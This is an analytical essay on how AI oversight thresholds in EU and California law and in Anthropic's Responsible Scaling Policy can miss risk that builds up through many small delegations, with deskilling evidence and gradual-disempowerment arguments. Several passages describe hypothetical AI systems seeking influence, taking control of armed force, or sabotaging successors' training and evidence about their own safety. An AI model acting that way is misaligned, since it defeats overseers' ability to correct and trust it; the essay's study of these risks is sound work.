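# AI oversight thresholds and the risk that builds up through small delegations

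## How threshold rules work and how small delegations escape them

A threshold trigger is a rule that imposes a duty or restriction only when a measured quantity passes a set limit. Governments and AI companies use such rules for much of their AI oversight. Above the limit, a developer has to test, report, add safeguards or stop. The approach suits a danger that arrives in one visible jump, such as a new model that can help someone build a weapon. It seems less suited to a danger that grows as people hand one small task after another to automated systems, because no single handover may be big enough to trigger the rule.

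The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, places any platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU in its strictest tier. On August 31, 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT joined that tier as a search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to minors, elections and public security, among other things. A search engine with 44 million users has none of these extra duties. The last few users needed to reach the threshold make little practical difference, but the law has to set a cutoff somewhere.

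### What the lines measure

The 45 million figure is a usage threshold, which is based on how much people rely on a system and what the system has access to, though a headcount is only a rough measure of either.

A compute threshold is set at an amount of computing power, either the power used to train a model or the power a chip offers. Training compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider then takes on extra duties (European Commission, *Article 51*). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about a thousand A100s would need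 a year to reach 10^25.

A capability threshold is defined by something an AI system is able to do. AI companies mostly write these thresholds themselves, in published safety policies, and test their models against them. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy also has one for automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that there was still no single set that everyone accepts.

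Lawmakers often mix these measures. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, starts at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. In the EU, officials may individually designate models that the compute threshold misses, based on factors such as number of users, level of autonomy and the tools a model can use, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. European law can therefore take reliance into account, but only if officials decide to use this power.

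### Why regulators and companies like them

A threshold lets everyone know in advance where the duties begin. It is also easy to check if the quantity is well chosen. Heim and Koessler make this case for training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify without learning trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers more or less automatically. California's legislators similarly chose a high revenue threshold for SB 53, raising it from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

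A company with a finished model and a launch date also has a strong incentive to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a threshold set beforehand makes this harder. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, count this as a main advantage of setting limits early, but acknowledge that the company can still cheat at an earlier stage by producing a conveniently low risk estimate.

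Experts seem fairly supportive of red lines set by a third party. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Between 51% and 78%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such red lines would reduce the danger, and 97% thought them technically feasible. Agreement was higher for incident reporting, at 70% to 91%. However, the survey told respondents to assume competent regulators and good execution, which is a strong assumption, and few respondents worked in industry.

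### Measuring risk itself

If the concern is harm, a threshold can limit the risk of harm directly, as aviation regulators do. In the US, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might be that a system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points.

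Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than compute or capability thresholds. Compute and capabilities are both proxies for risk, so thresholds based on them can flag a harmless model or pass a harmful one. Risk can also be measured in common units, such as expected deaths, which lets a company hold its cyber and biological dangers to the same standard. Otherwise, it may be strict about one and lax about the other without noticing.

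Nobody can estimate these risks reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to attack whom. Capabilities are much easier to evaluate, since testers can give the model a task and see what happens. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then traces the routes by which a model could cause harm, and then works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it to make decisions.

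This advice is sensible for the decisions it is meant for, but it is based on the premise that the risks could stem largely from a small number of high-stakes choices by AI companies, such as whether to begin a training run or release a model. After release, customers hand over a very large number of low-stakes choices to the model, and most of them happen outside the company that ran the tests.

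### Delegation and the errors nobody catches

Delegation means handing an automated system a task or decision that a person used to do or check. A clerk who still signs every letter but has stopped reading them has delegated the checking, even though the org chart looks the same. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, while *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes responsibility and accountability. Creeping delegation is delegation that grows in steps, each too small to prompt a review.

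A simple formula gives a rough idea of what can go wrong:

Expected uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × share of errors nobody catches

A hypothetical insurer lets an AI system decide small claims. At first it handles 1,000 claims a month and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 20 errors. Staff reread nearly everything and miss only 5% of the errors, so one a month gets through. Some years later the system handles 20,000 claims a month and gets only 0.5% wrong, which makes 100 errors. But staff can't read 20,000 files as carefully, and they miss half the errors, so 50 get through. Uncaught errors rose fiftyfold even though the error rate fell to a quarter of what it was, because the volume grew twentyfold and the share of errors that staff missed grew tenfold.

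The 50% figure is made up, but there are reasons to expect the uncaught share to move in that direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of work on automation and describes "approval fatigue", in which users who confirm one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. It also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and the irony, noted by the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, that the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get and the worse prepared they are when it fails. It is a position paper and gives no rate at which checking decays in an office like the insurer's.

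More delegation also doesn't have to mean worse oversight. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) makes the reasonable point that delegating a lot and stepping in promptly when something goes wrong may be better than delegating a little and never checking. If the insurer's staff missed only 1% of the errors in the 20,000 claims, just one error would again get through.

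The example treats all errors alike, though fifty late refunds may matter less than one wrongly refused operation. It also leaves out the benefits, such as customers getting their money in an hour, and the errors that people would have made. Suppose employees used to decide the other 19,000 claims, got 3% of them wrong, and their colleagues missed a tenth of those mistakes. Then 57 human errors a month were already getting through, and the handover made things slightly better overall. If the employees had got only 1% wrong, the figure would be 19, and the handover would have made things clearly worse. So a fiftyfold rise in the machine's uncaught errors doesn't settle whether the insurer should have delegated, though the insurer would probably want to know about it.

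### Five ways to miss the growth

The most basic problem with a threshold is that it may measure the wrong quantity. Sending more claims to a model doesn't change the compute used to train it, so it doesn't trigger a compute threshold. Anyone testing the insurer's system for accuracy would record an improvement. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, point out that the same model can summarise articles or support a doctor's decisions, and that the risk comes from the use. Even a usage threshold can count the wrong use. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million EU users behind ChatGPT's designation are users of its search function, who are only some of the people who use the chatbot. A complete count of users still wouldn't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe from someone who lets the system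 pay the bills.

A rule can also measure the right thing and still miss the growth, because each step stays below the threshold. If the insurer requires a review only when it hands over more than 2,000 additional claims at once, it can go from 1,000 to 20,000 in ten steps of 1,900 without a review. Engin and Hand give a less tidy example from finance. Lenders classified credit-scoring algorithms as "decision-support tools", and human reviewers deferred to them more and more, until the algorithms were making the decisions in practice but still had the old label. Engin and Hand don't measure how common this is.

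According to Koessler and colleagues, US regulators of rocket launches used to cap the risk from each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) at 30 in a million, and later replaced these caps with one of 100 in a million for all three together. The totals are about the same, so each separate cap had to be much stricter than the combined one. A per-step limit on delegation likewise needs to be much stricter than the limit on total risk if the risks from each step add up.

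The choice of baseline can also hide accumulated risk. If the insurer's fiftyfold rise in uncaught errors is spread evenly over twenty updates, each update increases them by about 22%. A reviewer who compares each update only with the previous one sees a modest increase over a level that somebody has already approved. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the risk that AI adds to an existing danger, but they concede that it is unclear whether the baseline should include the AI systems already in use. If it does, the assessment of each new release leaves out the risk added by those systems.

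Accumulation is harder still to see when many actors share the total. Twenty insurers with 1,000 automated claims each make as many automated decisions as one insurer with 20,000, yet a line at 5,000 per company catches only the big one. This is the price of sparing small actors. Heim and Koessler accept a version of it when they advise regulators to leave fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, out of the compute count. Many downstream developers fine-tune the same model again and again, usually with around 1% of the original compute, so measuring it each time would be impractical. They also report that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. (The EU and California do include fine-tuning.)

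Risk thresholds have a similar problem with causation. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to exclude harms to which an activity contributes only marginally, since otherwise almost everything would be in scope. That rule is practical, but accumulated harm consists of marginal contributions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls the resulting blind spot "trajectory neglect", in which a focus on catastrophes and identifiable incidents draws attention away from harms that build up through daily use. The paper offers mechanisms to investigate and doesn't assume that repeated use is harmful. The gradual disempowerment argument goes further and holds that people could lose control of society through a series of small steps.

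Finally, the measure may be a lagging indicator, showing a change only after it has happened. When ChatGPT entered the EU's top tier, its 159.1 million search users were already about three and a half times the required number, and the new duties were still months away. The delay came partly from slow counting and partly because officials had to settle whether a chatbot is a search engine, as Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued in 2023. Thresholds can also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's compute threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. In that case, the delay makes the rule cover more models than its drafters expected, rather than miss some.

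The lag could be worse for the insurer. It knows how many claims the system decides, but not how many of those decisions contain uncaught errors. Unless someone rechecks a sample of closed files, the first sign of trouble will probably be customer complaints. By then, the employees who used to decide those claims may be badly out of practice.

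## The argument that danger can build up with no single dangerous step

The idea that sensible small choices can add up to a result nobody wanted is older than modern AI. The economist Alfred Kahn described it in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", after Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Only the railway was a reliable way in and out of town in all weather. In good weather many travellers drove, flew or took the bus, which made sense for each trip. But the railway couldn't cover its costs from bad-weather days alone, so it ended the service.

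To test whether the town had lost out, Kahn imagined asking each resident how much they would pledge every year just to keep the trains available. If the pledges came to more than people had been spending on tickets, the residents had lost something they would gladly have paid for. Kahn thought they had, though his evidence was his own answer to the question. Nobody asked the residents, who only ever chose between a train and a car for the next trip. In 1982, the ecologist William Odum applied the idea to the environment. Almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of small conversions, and nobody ever made a decision about the marshes as a whole.

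Neither case is a catastrophe, but the same logic applies fairly directly to delegation. An insurer that hands another 1,900 claims to an AI system is deciding about those claims, not about whether to keep a department that can handle claims without the system.

### Two versions of the idea for AI

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend, described a possible AI catastrophe in two parts. Christiano doubted that one would start with a malicious system catching its makers by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", which Christiano thought could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, an insurer can easily measure how many files it closes and how customers rate the service. Fairness is much harder to measure, so a system trained on the easy numbers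 may improve them while its decisions become less fair. In the second part, training produces some systems that try to expand their own influence. These tend to spread if nobody weeds them out, and they could eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

The ending is more violent than many readers realised. In the comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording hid the possibility of AI systems taking control of armed force. Christiano agreed that the post had understated this, and said he expected a robot takeover perhaps a year or so after things went badly wrong. So even in this story, the slow part might be short. Christiano also thought it more likely than not that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

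In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Greenhouse gases are a similar case, since individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

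Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have got through the blackouts, but in this one they lead to economic collapse, riots and wars.

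This thought experiment shows that the route is coherent, not that it is likely. Much of the damage also comes from criminals and hostile states rather than from people delegating ordinary work. A capability threshold for cyberattacks might detect the trigger, but it would not address the unemployment and distrust that made the blackouts so destructive. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set a critical level for either of these.

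### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without the trigger. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence with no attack, no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no AI system that seeks power. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
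2. AI offers a competitive substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Each replacement is attractive to whoever makes it.
4. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other.
5. Eventually, reversing the process costs too much.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and pay for work about 60%, so companies need people both as customers and as workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police sometimes refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep states accountable. They point to "rentier states", which live mostly on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. This is decent evidence for the first step, but there are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and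 has remained one.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. A harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it, which has limited how much damage it can do to them. If AI systems produce and pass on most ideas, that limit weakens.

As for the second step, earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. With a calculator, a person still has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to choose the sum as well as do it, and then it is less clear what people would move on to. AI progress since the paper came out in January 2025 has made this step more plausible.

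The third step doesn't depend on anyone meaning harm. A company that insists on human checks everywhere will probably be slower and more expensive than its rivals. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but few similar requirements apply to AI. And if people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which makes that outcome more likely. States competing with each other face the same pressure.

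Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let the economy, culture and the state keep each other in check can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one place can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, people can afford to live, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

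The last step in the argument is that delegation becomes hard to reverse. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other options, and the system could stop them from rolling the changes back. Competition makes it expensive to pull back long before that point. A country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may end up poorer and weaker than its neighbours, so restraint works well only if most countries join in.

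Some evidence supports the first three steps, but the last two rest mainly on reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues don't put a probability on the conclusion, though they cite the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance of human extinction by a route of this kind. That is a personal estimate and a very high one. An argument with several steps is also weaker than it feels. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only about a 33% chance, though that would still be alarming.

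### Does delegation make work harder to take back?

Part of the fifth step is testable now. If people get worse at a task after a machine takes it over, taking it back is harder. Researchers have looked for this loss of skill in pilots and doctors, among others.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the route and guides the plane along it. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and counted errors.

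The pilots' manual flying skills seemed only slightly weakened. When arriving at the airport without the autopilot or its on-screen guidance, they missed 15% of their speed targets and 10% of their altitude targets, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 ever practised flying this way. Oddly, they did worst with partial automation. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 38% of speed targets when steering by hand with the computer's guidance, and 6% when flying without the guidance.

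The pilots' thinking had held up less well. The researchers had them navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which none of them practised any more, and only one avoided a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six didn't fly the correct heading afterwards, and three went below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still tune the radio, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next.

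The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong, 15 pilots followed the false numbers until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times. Recognising a fault and working out what it is are the skills that a person supervising a machine needs most, because both have to happen before the person can decide whether to take over.

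Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps pilots keep these skills only if they follow along while the computer works. Programmers can similarly stop paying attention and approve a coding agent's requests by habit. But it is hard to tell from 16 pilots, and another possible explanation is that weaker pilots' minds wander more.

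A bigger limitation is that nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, and the study had no comparison group that had flown without it. The study therefore found weak skills but did not show that they had declined. A decline is plausible, since all 16 said they had once had considerable training in beacon navigation, and a 1971 experiment found that pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills much better than their cognitive ones. The test was also somewhat artificial, because all 16 were volunteers and the second pilot in the cockpit was a member of the research team who did not offer the advice a real copilot would.

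*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compares how 19 doctors did at colonoscopies without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the three months after. The four Polish clinics began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021, and ran the software on some days and not on others. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

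| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means that doctors working without AI found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with the AI on, doctors did no better than before it arrived. If the effect is real, a clinic that compared only its AI days with its non-AI days would see an improvement of almost three percentage points and conclude that the software was helping.

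There are good reasons to be careful about blaming AI for the decline, though. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the before and after groups. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those clinics had simply had a lucky few months. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

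"Deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such people's skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to play down the possibility that something other than AI changed over time, but it also makes it odd that AI would have damaged those skills so quickly. They suggest that relying on AI might leave doctors less focused and less motivated when it is off. That explanation seems more believable, and lost focus is presumably easier to restore than lost skill.

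A second study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in doctors' results without AI across more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, doctors who already had high detection rates even improved. The study isn't decisive either, because its data came from a single centre and the research team included developers of the AI system. But it is longer and larger than the Polish study, so for now it is unclear whether doctors get worse at working without AI.

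So there is reasonable evidence that people who rely on automation can be poor at some of the tasks it does for them, especially diagnosis and keeping track of a situation. Neither study shows irreversible loss of skill. An airline can schedule more practice, and a clinic can turn the software off and accept a lower detection rate while its doctors readjust. The pilots and doctors had also learned their jobs largely by doing them, so neither study tests the more worrying case, in which experienced people retire and nobody has trained to replace them.

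Losing a skill is also different from losing influence, since a minister who can't write a tax code can still reject one. The forecast that people will permanently lose control of their institutions also depends on the competitive and political steps of the argument, which a simulator can't test.

### Would people let it happen?

Societies usually respond when their position gets worse. People form movements, governments change course, and trends reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out this kind of feedback, which would slow the danger, and include only feedback that makes it grow. What people believe about AI also affects the outcome, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers act on it. Jedlička therefore expects many branching futures and thinks a steady decline without serious opposition is unlikely.

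This is a good objection to anyone who treats the decline as inevitable, though it is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the usual means of resistance lose force as dependence on people declines. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a protest is more dangerous to a government if the police might join it. Correction may well happen, but it would have to come while people still have that leverage. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either, since fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

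Shulman raised a more optimistic objection in the exchange with Christiano. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media feeds that manipulate users to get clicks. The slow middle stage would then be unstable, and the world would end up either largely repaired or almost completely out of human control.

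Kulveit and colleagues answer that the overall result could get worse for people even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In Ithaca, for example, a perfectly loyal AI adviser would still have told each traveller to take the car on a sunny day. But the same adviser could have made Kahn's pledge scheme practical by asking every resident what the trains were worth to them and drawing up the contract. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on tools of roughly this kind, along with AI delegates that represent people's interests. Aligned AI would probably help a lot if people used it to act together and not just to pursue their separate interests faster.

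Others will object that institutions don't serve people especially well now, so there is less to lose. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions satisfy human preferences to some degree, and that AI could weaken whatever keeps them doing so. This is hard to deny. But being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Slaveholders treated slaves brutally while depending on their labour. For people whom the present system treats badly, it is unclear whether a state that needed them less would treat them worse.

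Finally, gradual change should leave time to act, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but the early signs might look like good news. In a simplified model in their paper, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise in the first stage of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. Anyone watching wages would see little reason to worry until late in the process. Kulveit and colleagues would rather track measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they admit that many institutions have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

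## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, 2023 to 2026

AI companies also delegate their own work to AI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on this. From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code each of its engineers added per day stayed about the same. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy and paste, and climbed faster in 2026, as newer models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

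An engineer who lets Claude run a test one month, and lets it fix whatever the test finds the next, never makes a decision big enough for anyone to review. This looks a lot like creeping delegation. But Anthropic does have a threshold for AI research that speeds itself up, which is where such delegation could lead. The threshold is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework first published in September 2023 and revised eight times since. In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met the threshold, so the rule can now be judged against a real case.

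### From fixed promises to version 3.4

In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to add matching safeguards if a model gained a listed dangerous ability, and not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. One of the listed abilities was autonomous replication, roughly a model's capacity to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0, in October 2024, to cover systems that can significantly advance AI development. The company worried that such systems could bring advances too fast for it to evaluate, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In March 2025 it split this threshold into a lower level, for fully automating entry-level research, and a higher one, for dramatically accelerating progress.

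Version 2.0 also had a cumulative rule, which many small improvements could trigger together. Anthropic promised a full round of testing whenever a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", meaning fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic had lengthened this interval from three months because teams were running frequent tests at the expense of better ones. It had also just finished a set of evaluations three days late. The rule was still in version 2.2, of May 2025, which changed only a detail of the security rules.

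Version 3.4 has no such trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not any model has crossed a threshold, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. This may be better, since a fixed schedule leaves less room for dispute about when a report is due. However, neither approach directly measures gradual increases in delegation. The old trigger depended on improvements to the model, so engineers could hand more and more work to an unchanged model for six months without triggering it. The new schedule doesn't specify what Anthropic must measure.

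In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and dropped its earlier commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates Anthropic's plans as a company from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own.

Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same point about countries that give up the economic benefits of AI. The argument is serious, but Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. A main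 reason for setting limits early was to restrain a company that is tempted to carry on, and a promise that lapses whenever rivals are close does little to achieve that.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reposted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The size of that gap matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development depend partly on its competitors. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Crossing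 the threshold could therefore still lead to a compulsory pause in principle, but only if Anthropic were well ahead of everyone or everyone else were being careful. In April 2026 the company added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and would strongly consider it.

### What the research threshold measures

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, gives two routes to the threshold. One is a model that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

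1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
2. The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
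3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3).

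Doubling the pace of discovery takes much more than twice the usual work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tries to estimate how much more, writing in a personal capacity. Discoveries don't increase in proportion to labour, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, a simple economic model implies that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to do four to nine times as much work to make discoveries two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times as much work, because easy ideas run out sooner when everybody works faster. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

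These numbers are rough, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. But if they are roughly right, staff would be doing several times their old workload by the time progress doubled, with AI doing most of the extra work. Nobody can check ten days' work in a day with the old level of care. So the threshold comes late in the process of delegation, even if well before a catastrophe.

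Anthropic widened this gap in July 2026, when it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if it was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Its reason was that the trend might continue rather than accelerate. That is reasonable for a rule about runaway progress, but it means that a company could hand over most of its research to AI and stay below the threshold for years if something else, such as a shortage of chips, held progress back. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

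### A line for systems that people rely on

Another threshold in the policy comes closer to measuring delegation. It covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. The concern is that these systems could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use internally, since those systems could tamper with the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety.

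The policy lists the threshold under "Capability or usage threshold", and it combines the two. A fairly weak model with wide access could cross it while a stronger model with little access stayed below. That seems right, and few other company rules that this kind of risk could trigger take reliance into account. But the policy doesn't specify how much reliance is "high". It could have limited the share of new code that no person reads, for example, or the number of critical systems a model can change without approval. Without such a figure, reliance can grow a little every month without anyone having to decide when it became high.

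Crossing the threshold also has mild consequences. Anthropic promises to describe its systems' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the latest Risk Report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

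### A threshold that became hard to rule out

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower research threshold, for entry-level work. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgment alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor, Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold, because Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required without first settling whether a model had crossed it.

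Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold, the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, in the rewrite. It kept much of the practical benefit because the sabotage reports continue as part of the Risk Reports. But it removed the threshold just as its models were getting close to it, and the remaining threshold was much further away.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the evidence was not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it included internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model.

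METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A rule that tests only for full automation will miss all the earlier stages of delegation. METR recommended that Anthropic also report leading indicators, which change before the main trend does.

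METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own evaluations of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a whole field of research. This is decent evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came too late to inform the decision to release it.

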